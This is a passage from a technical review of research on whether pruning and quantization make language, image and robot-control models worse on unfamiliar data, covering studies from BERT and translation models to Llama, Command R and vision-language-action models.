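| HANS | 30,000 | 59.8 | 55.5 | 52.8 | −7.0 |
| FEVER, familiar | | 86.2 | 86.5 | 86.3 | +0.1 |
| FEVER symmetric 1 | 712 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 56.9 | −2.0 |
| FEVER symmetric 2 | 712 | 64.5 | 64.6 | 63.3 | −1.2 |
| QQP, familiar | | 90.9 | 90.7 | 90.2 | −0.7 |
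| PAWS-wiki | 8,000 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 45.9 | −3.0 |
| PAWS-qqp | 677 | 34.7 | 33.5 | 31.8 | −2.9 |

Most of the accuracy loss on HANS occurred at low sparsity. At 20% sparsity, accuracy had fallen 4.3 points on HANS but risen slightly on MNLI, so a developer who checked only MNLI would have missed the loss.

The FEVER results are weak evidence, since a fall of 2 points on 712 examples is only about 14 answers. PAWS-wiki is large enough for a 3-point fall to matter. Accuracy on PAWS was below 50%, the level of guessing, before pruning and fell further after it. This suggests that the pruned models followed the misleading pattern more often, since a model that had only lost information should have drifted towards 50%.

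Removing whole attention heads had a similar effect. Du and colleagues made three versions of BERT, each without 28 of its 144 heads. All three stayed within 0.2 points of the dense model on MNLI but lost 4.3 to 6.1 points on HANS.

The weakness also showed up within MNLI itself. Earlier researchers had divided its held-out examples into easy ones, which a shortcut solves, and hard ones. At 40% sparsity, the model got 91.0% of the easy examples right and 74.9% of the hard ones, a gap of 16.1 points. The gap grew to 22.7 points at 85% sparsity. The team then tried to reproduce this division using only pruning, labelling an example "hard" if the model's error on it varied a lot across five levels of sparsity. These labels matched the existing ones 82.8% of the time, so the examples whose error varied a lot were mostly the ones that shortcuts get wrong.

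Some of this may happen because the pruned models are less capable overall. Du and colleagues also tested an unpruned model with half of BERT's layers, pretrained from scratch, which scored 81.6% on MNLI and 52.2% on HANS. BERT at 70% sparsity scored almost the same, 81.8% and 52.2%. Lower overall capability can't explain the result at 20% sparsity, though, because that model was no weaker on MNLI. The training schedule might explain part of it, since longer fine-tuning can improve accuracy on unfamiliar data. Every model had the same five passes through the training set, but the pruned ones also had to adjust to losing weights during those passes.

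### Translation outside the training domain

Ahia and colleagues trained models on religious magazines to translate from English into German, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa. In the main experiment, each language had only 200,000 training sentences. They started the models from random weights and removed the smallest weights during training. On a random sample of new sentences from the magazines, translation quality, measured in BLEU, fell little even after heavy pruning.

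| Language | Dense | 80% sparse | 90% sparse | 98% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 23.80 | 24.47 | 23.08 | 13.78 |
| Yoruba | 28.45 | 28.66 | 27.42 | 18.34 |
| Igbo | 36.68 | 37.19 | 35.93 | 26.02 |
| Hausa | 33.81 | 34.33 | 33.20 | 24.99 |

In all four languages, the 90%-sparse models were slightly worse than the dense ones on magazine text, by 0.6 to 1.0 BLEU, but better on text from other domains. The improvement generally appeared between about 70% and 95% sparsity. Every model still translated unfamiliar text worse than magazine text, especially the Quran and software documentation. Some test sets were small (the smallest had 120 sentences), so the consistency across languages and domains is more convincing than any single score.

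When the team trained a German model on all 1.9 million available sentences, the extra data improved the translations at every level of sparsity, and the pruned models no longer beat the dense one. They show this on one test set, 10,145 everyday sentences from the website Tatoeba.

Ahia and colleagues attribute the benefit to reduced memorisation. A dense model can store rare details of its training text, including names, fixed phrases and errors that are useless elsewhere. A pruned model has less room for these details, so it must rely on more general patterns. To test this, they grouped German sentences by how common their words were in the training data and compared scores on training sentences with scores on new ones. The "common" test set contains sentences that occur often across the magazines' different languages.

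| How typical the sentence is | Training: dense | Training: 90% sparse | Random test: dense | Random test: 90% sparse | Common test: dense | Common test: 90% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.04 | 24.93 | 22.35 | 23.08 | 31.41 | 29.45 |
| Middle | 80.09 | 26.82 | 23.99 | 23.58 | 35.37 | 34.68 |
| High | 78.91 | 28.58 | 25.47 | 24.86 | 48.56 | 48.05 |

The dense model had memorised much of its training text. On the least typical sentences, it scored 62.04 in training but 22.35 on the random test. The pruned model scored about the same on both, 24.93 and 23.08.

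The evidence that pruning mainly prevents memorisation of *rare* material is much weaker. On training sentences, the dense model led by 37 BLEU in the least typical group and by more than 50 in the other two, so pruning reduced memorisation in all three groups. On the least typical sentences in the random test set, the pruned model led by only 0.73 BLEU, and it trailed by 1.96 BLEU in the same group of the common test set. Over the whole random test set, the dense German model still scored higher, 23.80 BLEU to 23.08.

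The number of weights alone doesn't determine how well a model translates. A small dense model with 14 million weights scored 15.40 on the random German test, far below the 90%-sparse model, even though the sparse model had only 4.6 million weights left. The sparse model keeps the large model's depth and width, and training can determine which connections remain.

People noticed little difference between the dense and 90%-sparse translations. Raters scored 500 pairs per language and test set on a six-point scale, excluding pairs in which the two translations were identical. On average, Yoruba raters scored both models the same, Igbo and Hausa raters gave the pruned model up to 0.09 points more, and German raters gave it 0.11 to 0.14 points less. In German, the dense translation won 31% of the comparisons on common sentences and the pruned one won 23%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.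 The Igbo and Hausa differences could be due to chance, and only one person rated each translation in the three African languages. All the rated sentences came from the magazines, so the ratings don't show whether people would notice the improvement in other domains.

### Why did the two studies disagree?

The amount of training data probably explains part of the disagreement. A model with 60 million weights can memorise much of a collection of 200,000 sentences, so limiting its capacity may help. BERT, by contrast, had learned from a huge amount of general text before fine-tuning, and pruning could destroy knowledge that was useful beyond MNLI. But this explanation is incomplete, because with 1.9 million sentences pruning only stopped helping on Tatoeba, whereas it clearly hurt performance on HANS.

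The tests also measure different things. Suppose 95 of 100 training examples follow a simple rule and 5 are exceptions. A pruned model with limited capacity may keep the rule and lose the exceptions. It will then do worse on a test made up largely of exceptions, such as HANS. But if the exceptions are peculiarities of religious magazines, losing them won't hurt the model's translations of software documentation. The same change could therefore lower the model's score in one study and raise it in the other.

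The translation results offer some support for this account, but the support depends on how the loss is measured. At 98% sparsity, BLEU scores fell by 26–42% on random sentences and by 20–29% on common ones. The losses in BLEU points were similar, at 8.8–10.7 on random sentences and 7.4–11.0 on common ones. Starting scores were lower on the random sentences, so a similar loss in points was a larger percentage loss.

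The timing of pruning is another possible cause. Both teams pruned during training, but the translation models started from random weights and BERT from pretrained ones. Pruning pretrained translation models would be a more useful comparison, but Ahia and colleagues left that to future work. The amount of German data is the only one of these factors that either team varied on its own. Neither result applies directly to one-shot pruning, because in both cases the remaining weights could adjust as training continued.

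### Lessons from image models

Image classifiers take little compute to train, so researchers can compare many more combinations of pruning method and model than they can with language models. They usually test classifiers on unfamiliar data by adding noise, blur, fog or other corruption to ordinary pictures. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) measured how far they could prune a classifier before its accuracy fell more than half a percentage point below the original's. They removed small weights in stages and retrained the model after each stage.

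| Model | Safe sparsity, ordinary images | Safe sparsity, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| WRN16-8 | 98.0% | 95.7% |
| VGG16 | 98.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet20 | 84.9% | 66.7% |
| ResNet18 | 85.8% | 63.6% |

The limits for corrupted images are averages over many kinds of corruption. For some kinds of noise, ResNet20 could lose almost no weights safely. The first two models looked equally easy to prune on ordinary images, but corruption lowered the limit by 2 points for one and 17 for the other. When Liebenwein and colleagues included corrupted images in training and retraining, the models regained much of their lost tolerance for pruning, even on kinds of corruption left out of training. Those kinds were still broadly similar to the ones included, and the team expected less benefit for completely different changes.

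Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argued that such losses come from the choice of pruning method. They compared six methods on five networks, at sparsities from 50% to 95%, training each combination five times on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The methods fall into three groups:

- Traditional methods remove small weights during training, or remove them at the end and then fine-tune the rest. Both made the classifiers less robust, especially at high sparsity.
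- Rewinding methods train the network, prune it, reset the surviving weights or the learning rate to an earlier stage, and train again. These gave moderate improvements in accuracy and robustness.
- Initialisation methods leave the weights at their random starting values and search for a subset that already works as a classifier. These gave the largest gains in robustness, sometimes with slightly lower accuracy on ordinary images.

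Ahia and colleagues pruned their models during training, so the same method hurt image classifiers but helped translation models. Scarce training data can't fully explain the difference, since CIFAR-10, an image dataset, is small too, with only 50,000 training images. Corrupted images are also a different kind of unfamiliar data from text on a new subject.

The effect of pruning depends on the network as well as the method. In *Models Out Of Line*, Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) pruned three networks with the same families of methods and looked for a property that would predict which ones became robust. They tried accuracy on ordinary images, how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input, and how smoothly predictions change as one image turns into another. None predicted robustness consistently. Accuracy on ordinary images predicted accuracy under changes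 in brightness well, but accuracy under fine-grained noise poorly. With the initialisation methods, the networks that did better on ordinary images sometimes did worse on noisy ones.

The methods that helped image classifiers would be hard to apply to a large language model. Rewinding requires training the model repeatedly, and the initialisation methods search a random network instead of compressing a trained one. One-shot pruning most resembles removing weights at the end of training, which harmed image classifiers, but it omits the fine-tuning that normally follows.

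### Large language models

The evidence for large language models is limited, partly because nobody can be sure which data is unfamiliar to them. *Model Hemorrhage and the Robustness Limits of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes poor performance across domains in its definition of what can go wrong when developers alter a model, but that definition doesn't show how often this happens. Most available measurements compare tasks or kinds of text that the model was probably trained on.

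Some of the most detailed results come from *DRPruning* (Deng, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), which tested a structured pruning method designed to even out losses between domains. The researchers cut Llama2-7B from 6.7 to 2.7 billion weights, then retrained it on 50 billion tokens. This is far more retraining than one-shot pruning allows, but they also reported scores from before retraining.

| Task | Dense | After pruning | After retraining |
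|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 78.1 | 67.1 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 79.0 | 48.1 | 69.2 |
| SQuAD, questions about a given passage | 40.0 | 17.1 | 44.7 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 64.2 | 11.8 | 43.3 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 44.2 | 24.9 | 27.0 |

The retrained model had lost about 10% of its margin over guessing on PIQA, where guessing scores 50%, but about 90% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%. It did better than the dense model when the answer was in a passage it was given, as in SQuAD, but recovered only part of its ability to recall facts for TriviaQA. Larger models may tolerate more pruning. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which Llama-2-70B kept high accuracy on MMLU after losing 40% of its layers.

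Deng and colleagues also tested models on seven kinds of text, with 400 questions for each. The model had to choose between the real continuation of a sentence and a wrong one written by GPT-4o. The paper gives no scores for the unpruned model, so we can't directly measure how much accuracy fell in each domain. But they pruned the same original to two sizes, and comparing these shows where heavier pruning did the most damage. Between the 2.7-billion-weight and 1.3-billion-weight versions, accuracy fell from 87.5% to 33.5% on Wikipedia and from 86.8% to 48.0% on books, but only from 99.0% to 94.8% on code from GitHub. Two other pairs of pruned models similarly lost 58 and 60 points on Wikipedia but only 7 and 2 on code.

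The test itself may explain part of these differences. A score of 33.5% on a question with two options is well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the smaller model usually chose GPT-4o's sentence over the real one. It may have been biased toward smooth, predictable prose, which would be less of a problem with code. The retraining data included all seven kinds of text, so the results show uneven damage across familiar domains but don't show what happens in unfamiliar ones.

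A comparison of two text collections gives no consistent answer either. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) introduces a structured pruning method intended to preserve abilities beyond the calibration text. It reports perplexity on Wikipedia articles (WikiText-2) and newspaper text (Penn Treebank) for LLaMA2-13B with half of the model removed. The newspaper text was much harder for the unpruned model to predict, with a perplexity of 54.4 compared with 11.0 for the Wikipedia articles. The table shows how many times higher perplexity was after pruning.

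| Method | Wikipedia articles | Newspaper text |
|---|---|---|
| FLAP | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| FLAP with GPrune-LLM | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Wanda-sp | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Wanda-sp with GPrune-LLM | 2.6 | 2.3 |

FLAP and Wanda-sp are two existing methods for structured pruning. Only plain FLAP reduced performance more, in relative terms, on the newspaper text, so pruning doesn't always do more harm on text that is harder for the dense model. As with the image classifiers, the pruning method affects which data has the larger loss in performance.

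*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that unstructured one-shot pruning hurt LLaMA-3.1-8B much more in some areas than in others. When the calibration text was heavy in mathematics, the model pruned with Wanda kept 92% of the unpruned model's performance in its best area and 45% in its worst, with an average of 65% over the four areas tested. The model pruned with SparseGPT kept 95% in its best area and 49% in its worst, with an average of 71%.

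The choice of calibration text affected SparseGPT more than Wanda. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* suggests this is because SparseGPT also uses the text to adjust the remaining weights. One-shot pruning may therefore hurt performance most on data that least resembles the calibration text, even if the dense model was trained on plenty of such data.

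## Does quantization make a model worse on data unlike its training data?

In most experiments, 8-bit quantization has done little harm on unfamiliar data. At 4 and 3 bits, the results vary with the rounding method and even more with the model. Some of the largest experiments used robot-control or image models, so their results apply only partly to language models.

### Altered styles and unanswerable questions

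Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, tested the 13-billion-weight version of Llama-2-Chat, a conversational model from Meta. They rounded its weights to 8, 4 and 3 bits with AWQ and GPTQ, then compared the quantized models with the dense original and with the dense 7-billion-weight version.

The test of unfamiliar data has two parts. The first rewords text in an unusual style, such as Shakespearean English. A robust model should answer as accurately as it did with the original wording. The second includes some questions beyond the model's knowledge, and the model should decline these and answer the rest. The final score combines the refusal rate with "meaningful accuracy", the share of correct answers among the questions the model did not refuse.

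AWQ kept the dense model's robustness at 8, 4 and 3 bits. GPTQ kept it at 8 bits but lost much of it at 4 and 3 bits. The 3-bit GPTQ model mostly failed by refusing too often, while the 4-bit model mostly failed by answering out-of-scope questions badly. Yet at 4 bits, both methods stayed close to the dense model on the MMLU exam questions.

Part of GPTQ's loss may come from trouble following the answer format rather than from the unfamiliar content. No version of the model refused any MMLU question, so MMLU could not reveal this problem. In the study's other tests, GPTQ models at 4 and 3 bits often gave contradictory or invalid answers, and their accuracy on deliberately misleading text fell by more than 10%.

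The smaller dense model did better on unfamiliar data than the larger one and all its quantized versions. On out-of-scope questions without worked examples, its accuracy was nearly double the larger model's, although it refused more often. Refusing can raise meaningful accuracy. Suppose two models can each answer 20 of 100 questions correctly. One answers all 100 and gets 20% right. The other refuses 50 that it would have gotten wrong and gets 20 of the remaining 50 right, or 40%. The smaller model may therefore have scored higher because it refused more often, not because it could answer more questions correctly. Compression could also change a model's score just by changing how often it refuses.

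Some of the differences may also be due to chance in how a particular quantization rounded the weights. On a test of fairness, GPTQ did worse at 4 bits than at 3. Lu and colleagues combined the answers of the 8-, 4- and 3-bit copies by vote, and the combined answers beat the dense 13-billion-weight model by up to 5.8%, partly because the copies tended to fail on different questions. The combined answers still did not match the smaller dense model.

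### Long inputs

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, tested two Llama 3.1 models and three Qwen2.5 models on 9,700 examples. In some tasks, the model had to find facts hidden in passages of 8,000, 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. In others, it had to check claims about whole novels, write biographies or write stories to given specifications.

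Across all the tasks, the two 8-bit methods lost less than 1 point on average. At 4 bits, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9. Losses on fact-finding grew with passage length, reaching an average of 23 points at 128,000 tokens with the worst method. But losses differed widely between models. On a fact-finding test in 26 languages, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6.

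Unfamiliarity may not be the main reason quantized models lose performance on long inputs. The Qwen2.5 models originally handled 32,000 tokens and needed an extension technique to reach 128,000, so the longest passages should have been less familiar to them than to Llama 3.1, yet Llama lost more overall. Mekala and colleagues suggest that the losses come from rounding errors that build up in the numbers that encode each token's position. Such errors would grow with length even on familiar text.

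Two of the smaller losses also need careful interpretation. Checking claims about novels showed little damage, but the dense models averaged only about 30%, and guessing gives 25%. In the biographies, 4-bit rounding lowered accuracy most for very well-known subjects, by up to 3.7 points. Accuracy on obscure subjects was already low, so it had less room to fall. Most of the decline came from biographies that contained no checkable claim. Llama 3.1 70B produced these 29% of the time at full precision and 52% with NF4. As with Llama-2-Chat, part of the damage was a change in how often the model answered.

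### Robot-control models

In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) ran a more controlled test on four vision-language-action models, which use camera images and a written instruction to produce a robot's movements. They tested the models on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and on LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, wording of the instruction and four other conditions. They used exactly the same altered tasks for each quantized model and its unquantized version.

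They compared plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ with two methods designed for robots, ActQuant and QuantVLA. The table shows selected changes in success rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Method | Standard tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Plain rounding, 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5 | GPTQ, 4 bits | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 4 bits | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |
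| π0.5 | Plain rounding, 3 bits | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, 4 bits | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA | Plain rounding, 4 bits | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| UniVLA | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| UniVLA | GPTQ, 4 bits | +1.5 | −1.5 |

Several losses did not show up on the standard tasks because the dense models already succeeded on 93–98% of them. At 4 bits, neither AWQ nor GPTQ was significantly more robust than plain rounding on any of the four models, and AWQ was significantly worse on UniVLA, by 2.4 points. On GR00T, GPTQ stayed closer to the dense model's movements than plain rounding did (a 0.5% difference compared with 1.6%), but it did no better on the altered tasks. The tests could reliably detect differences of about 2 to 2.5 points, so smaller losses may have gone unnoticed.

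GPTQ was the weaker method on Llama-2-Chat but did better than AWQ on UniVLA. A method's robustness on one model therefore doesn't reliably predict its robustness on another.

Like the quantized robot models, a quantized text model can probably score almost perfectly on a standard test and still do worse than the original under harder conditions. The most relevant of these conditions for text is reworded instructions, where QuantVLA lost 6.6 points and 4-bit ActQuant lost 6.2. But both methods also round activations to 8 bits, and Bukhari and colleagues could not tell how much of the loss this caused.

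The size of these losses may not carry over to text models. A robot's mistakes can affect its later actions for up to 520 steps, and three of the four models produce continuous movements, in which a small error may not matter. UniVLA, which chooses from a fixed set of tokens as a text model does, was the only model that performed significantly worse with the general-purpose methods at 4 bits. OpenVLA-OFT contains a similar language model but produces continuous movements, and it had no significant loss with those methods after correction for multiple tests. Text models could therefore be more vulnerable than most of these robots, although a comparison of two models that also differ in other ways can't settle the question.

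### Do rounding and unfamiliar data compound each other's effects?

If the effects of quantization and unfamiliar data compound rather than add up, quantization should lower the score by more points as the data becomes less familiar, instead of by the same number throughout. LIBERO-plus has five levels of difficulty, so it can be used to test this directly. The table gives the change from the dense model, in points.

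| Difficulty | π0.5, ActQuant, 3 bits | GR00T, QuantVLA, 4 bits | UniVLA, plain rounding, 4 bits | π0.5, plain rounding, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | −0.3 | +1.8 | −5.5 | −1.8 |
| 2 | −3.2 | −0.2 | −3.0 | +0.2 |
| 3 | −8.4 | −4.0 | −1.6 | +1.1 |
| 4 | −7.3 | −5.0 | +0.3 | +2.1 |
| 5 (strongest) | −6.7 | −12.4 | −0.4 | −0.7 |

The effects compounded in the first two cases. ActQuant's loss in points peaked at level 3, but as a share of the dense model's success rate it was largest at level 5, at about 12%. UniVLA's dense success rate fell from 79.6% at level 1 to 25.6% at level 5, and its loss instead shrank, both in points and as a share of that rate, from 7% to under 2%. Plain rounding of π0.5 showed no clear trend.

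Bukhari and colleagues suggest that an error too small to matter on easy inputs can change the model's decision when the options' scores are already close. For example, if rounding shifts the scores of two options by up to 0.5 relative to each other, the right option still wins with a lead of 3, but it may lose if unfamiliar data has cut that lead to 0.3.

On a multiple-choice test, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can nearly cancel, so accuracy doesn't necessarily fall as more answers change. But there are many more ways to fail at a long task than to succeed, so random changes should do more harm than good. If so, compounding should be easier to see in long generated answers than in multiple choice, but the robot experiments don't test that.

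Altered tasks also expose the effects of small changes other than rounding, such as a change of software. The team ran the same 16-bit π0.5 model on two programs. The success rates were about equal on the standard tasks but differed by 3.7 points on the altered ones. About half of that gap seems to come from one program reusing the same random noise each time it generated movements. Researchers who compare models across programs could therefore mistake a software difference for an effect of quantization.

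The evidence that quantization hurts text models more on unfamiliar data is suggestive at best. GPTQ hurt Llama-2-Chat more on unfamiliar data than on MMLU, but the tests had different formats, which could explain the gap. Quantization also did more damage on long passages, but the cause may be accumulated rounding errors rather than unfamiliarity. A better test would take one set of questions, make them less like the training data in steps, and give every version to both the unquantized and the quantized model.

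### When lower precision helps

Rounding can improve some kinds of reliability. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) ran more than 700,000 evaluations of ten vision-language models such as CLIP, which label a picture by comparing it with written descriptions. They used 16 quantization methods, half of which trained the model further to adapt it to rounding. The main robustness results come from 8-bit models that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on ordinary pictures.

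| Kind of reliability | Effect of quantization |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy, blurred, brightened or contrast-altered pictures | Improved by 8.9% on average, in relative terms |
| Accuracy on drawings, other changes of style and difficult photographs | Usually fell slightly |
| Resistance to misleading backgrounds | Fell with most methods, especially with 4-bit weights |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | Often improved in models trained on curated data, worsened in models trained on noisy web data |
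| Telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones | Mostly held up, with small gains in some models |

In the team's explanation, a model describes a picture with many features, some of which vary far more than others. A rounding step of 0.1 produces a typical error of about 0.03, which barely affects a feature that varies by 2 from picture to picture but hides one that varies by 0.02. The features that vary most tend to represent broad shapes, while those that vary least represent fine detail. A model that relies less on fine detail is less sensitive to noise, but it has less information to use when a drawing lacks the usual colours and textures.

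Bouguerra and colleagues split the features of a CLIP model into groups by how much they varied. After quantization, the eight most variable features alone classified pictures more accurately than they had in the original model, while the features beyond the 64th were less accurate than before.

The loss of detail can also make a model rely more on shortcuts, such as recognising a wolf by the snow behind it. Simple post-training rounding widened the relative accuracy gap between ordinary and misleading pictures by 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. Du and colleagues found a similar weakness in pruned BERT models. One quantization method avoided the problem at 8 and 6 bits by rotating the activations before rounding, which spreads outliers across many channels, and then training the size of the rounding steps.

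These gains come from models selected because they kept their accuracy, so they don't show that rounding usually makes a model more reliable. Across the wider experiment, simple post-training rounding lost more than 5% of accuracy in 62% of evaluations. Some of the improvement in confidence also came from a separate adjustment, in which the team retuned a single number that scales the rounded models' confidence. After that, their average calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 1.1%, compared with 6.9% for the original models, which did not get the same retuning.

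It is also unclear whether text models would benefit. Noise in a picture mostly disturbs fine detail, but changing one letter in a text can alter its meaning. The text part of these models was also more fragile than the image part. Rounding both parts without further training raised calibration error by 98%.

### Error guarantees after a change of precision

Even on familiar data, quantization can invalidate earlier measurements of a model's reliability. Conformal prediction uses a model's probabilities to choose a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In a common version, the developer takes questions with known answers and scores each one as 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The threshold is the value that 90% of these scores do not exceed. If the threshold is 0.8, the system returns every answer with a probability of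 at least 0.2. The guarantee holds only if the scores in use come from the same process as the scores that set the threshold.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, changed that process but kept the kind of questions the same. They tested eight small language models on four sets of questions, running each model in 12 combinations of three precisions (16 bits, 8 bits and NF4) and four softmax temperatures.

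On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, NF4 models at a temperature of 0.5 included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the threshold came from the same combination of number format and temperature. With thresholds from the other 11 combinations, they did so 63.9% of the time on average. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 91.2% to 82.7%.

Most of this drop probably comes from temperature. Nine of the 11 mismatched combinations had a different temperature, and only two differed in precision alone. A low temperature concentrates probability on the model's most probable answer, so a correct answer that was less probable can easily fall outside a threshold set at a higher temperature.

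Changing only the precision moved coverage (the share of answer sets that include the right answer) by about 3 points for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU-Pro. This rough estimate comes from a method in the audit that uses the most cautious of the 12 thresholds. Here that was practically the threshold for NF4 at a temperature of 0.5, and with it the NF4 model had 90.2% coverage. Average coverage across the three precisions at that temperature was 92.1%, which implies about 93% for the 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The same calculation gives less than 1 point for Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, and about 4 points for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on DBpedia-14, a text classification task.

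In these cases, coverage rose because the threshold came from the less precise model. A developer is more likely to set the threshold on a dense model and then deploy a quantized one. For these models, doing so would lower coverage to below 90%, though not necessarily by as much as it rose here.

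## How much do different languages lose under quantization?

Translated tests contain the same questions in many languages, so they are closer to a controlled comparison than most tests of unfamiliar data. At 8 bits, researchers have found little loss in any language. At 4 bits, the average loss is usually a few per cent, but it is much larger in some languages than in others. At 2 bits, a model can translate into French almost as well as before quantization but can hardly translate into Bengali.

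### The first broad comparison

Marchisio and colleagues at the AI company Cohere quantized four of its multilingual models: Command R+ (103 billion weights), Command R (35 billion) and two sizes of Aya 23 (35 billion and 8 billion). They tested the Command models in English, Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish. They tested the Aya models in these languages and 13 others, including Hindi, Turkish and Ukrainian.

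The main tests were machine-translated MMLU exam questions, translation to and from English, and MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems that humans translated into several languages. Another test checked whether the model answered in the language the user wanted. The Aya models were also tested on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test.

At 8 bits, the average relative change in score outside English was between −0.8% and +0.3% for every model. The clearest exception was mathematics on Command R, where rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits lowered the average score outside English from 49.8% to 47.1% but left the English score at 58.5%.

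Losses at 4 bits depended on the task and the rounding method. The table shows the average relative change outside English.

| Model | 4-bit method | Exam questions | Mathematics | Translation from English | Translation into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | One scale per column | −4.3% | −8.8% | −1.6% | −1.6% |
| Command R+ | Group-wise, with GPTQ | −1.4% | −2.9% | +0.4% | −0.5% |
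| Command R | Group-wise, with GPTQ | −2.0% | −13.1% | −1.9% | −0.7% |
| Aya 23 35B | NF4 | −2.7% | −6.0% | −1.4% | −1.2% |
| Aya 23 8B | NF4 | −3.2% | −7.5% | −1.8% | −1.0% |

Mathematics scores fell more than those of any other test in the table on every model except the smaller Aya, which lost more on Belebele (8.5%). Mathematics is probably vulnerable because the model has to write out a solution, and an early mistake can spoil the later steps. On Command R, the mathematics score fell by 17.3% in Chinese and 16.7% in German, but only 2.2% in English. The unquantized model was almost as good at mathematics in German (56.6%) as in English (58.5%), so a low starting score can't explain the German loss. MGSM has only 250 problems per language, which makes any single figure noisy, but all five other languages lost between 4.5 and 9.4 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for English.

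English did not always lose less than other languages. The next table averages the tests that the team could also run in English. These were exam questions and mathematics for both model families, plus answering in the right language for the Command models and Belebele for the Aya models.

| Model | 4-bit method | English | All other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | One scale per column | −3.7% | −4.3% |
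| Command R+ | Group-wise, with GPTQ | −2.0% | −1.5% |
| Command R | Group-wise, with GPTQ | −1.2% | −5.2% |
| Aya 23 35B | NF4 | −2.5% | −5.3% |
| Aya 23 8B | NF4 | −6.0% | −7.6% |

Only Command R and the larger Aya model show a wide gap. On Command R+ with group-wise scales, English lost slightly more than the other languages.

The Aya models also took three tests of a kind absent from their training data, such as choosing the right ending for a story. At 4 bits, their scores in languages other than English fell by only 0.2% to 0.3%. The unfamiliar kind of task therefore did not make the loss larger, although in all three tests the model chooses an answer instead of writing one.

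### Alphabets and amounts of training data

Marchisio and colleagues concluded that quantization does more harm in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. Their best-known figures come from Command R+, quantized to 4 bits with one scale per column. Its performance fell by an average of 0.7% in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, and by 1.9% in Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

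Much of that gap comes from the test of whether the model answers in the right language. When an English prompt asked for an answer in another language, quantization raised the pass rate by 2.9% for the Latin-alphabet group and lowered it by 0.4% for the others. Without this part of the test, the average losses would be about 1.6% and 2.3%, and the gap would narrow from 1.2 points to 0.7.

The two groups also overlap, since Italian lost 1.2% and Arabic lost 1.0%. Korean had the largest loss, at 2.9%. With group-wise scales, which developers are more likely to use at 4 bits, the group averages were 0.4% and 0.7%, and Portuguese lost the most. On Command R, the gap was wider again, with averages of 0.4% and 1.5%.

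The amount of training text in each language could explain the pattern better than the alphabet. Cohere has not published its training data, so the team used each language's share of mC4, a public collection of web text, as a stand-in. Across nine languages, this share accounted for 24% of the variation in Command R+'s losses at 8 bits (R² = 0.24) and 63% at 4 bits with one scale per column.

Nine languages are too few to measure such a relationship precisely. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 4-bit R² runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the 8-bit R² could easily be due to chance. No language changed by more than 0.4% at 8 bits, so there was little variation to explain.

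mC4 is also a doubtful stand-in for Cohere's own training mixture, which may be quite different. It has 39 gigabytes of Chinese text, less than the 57 it has of Arabic. The three languages with the least text in mC4 (Korean, Chinese and Arabic) all use non-Latin scripts, so it is hard to separate the two explanations. Japanese is the only useful comparison, because it also uses a non-Latin script but has about as much text as Italian and Portuguese. It lost 1.4%, compared with 1.2% for Italian and 0.8% for Portuguese, and these differences are too small to settle the question.

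### Answering in the right language

A multilingual model sometimes replies in the wrong language, which researchers call language confusion. Marchisio and colleagues tested for it with prompts written in the language the user wanted, and with English prompts that asked for an answer in another language, for example to explain in Spanish a misconception about AI. A program identified the language of each line, and a response passed only if every line was in the right language.

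With prompts in the desired language, the Command models passed at least 98% of the time before and after quantization. English prompts were harder.

| Version | Command R+ | Command R |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 91.5% | 66.5% |
| 8-bit weights | 91.2% | 66.3% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 90.4% | 68.9% |
| 4-bit, group-wise | 90.5% | 67.1% |
| 4-bit, one scale per column | 92.8% | not tested |

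On Command R+, the crudest rounding gave the highest pass rate, although it lowered scores the most on exam questions and mathematics. The pass rate rose from 91.2% to 95.9% in Spanish but fell from 91.1% to 88.9% in Korean. Nobody has explained this. A higher pass rate doesn't mean better answers, because a response can pass the test and still be wrong or badly written.

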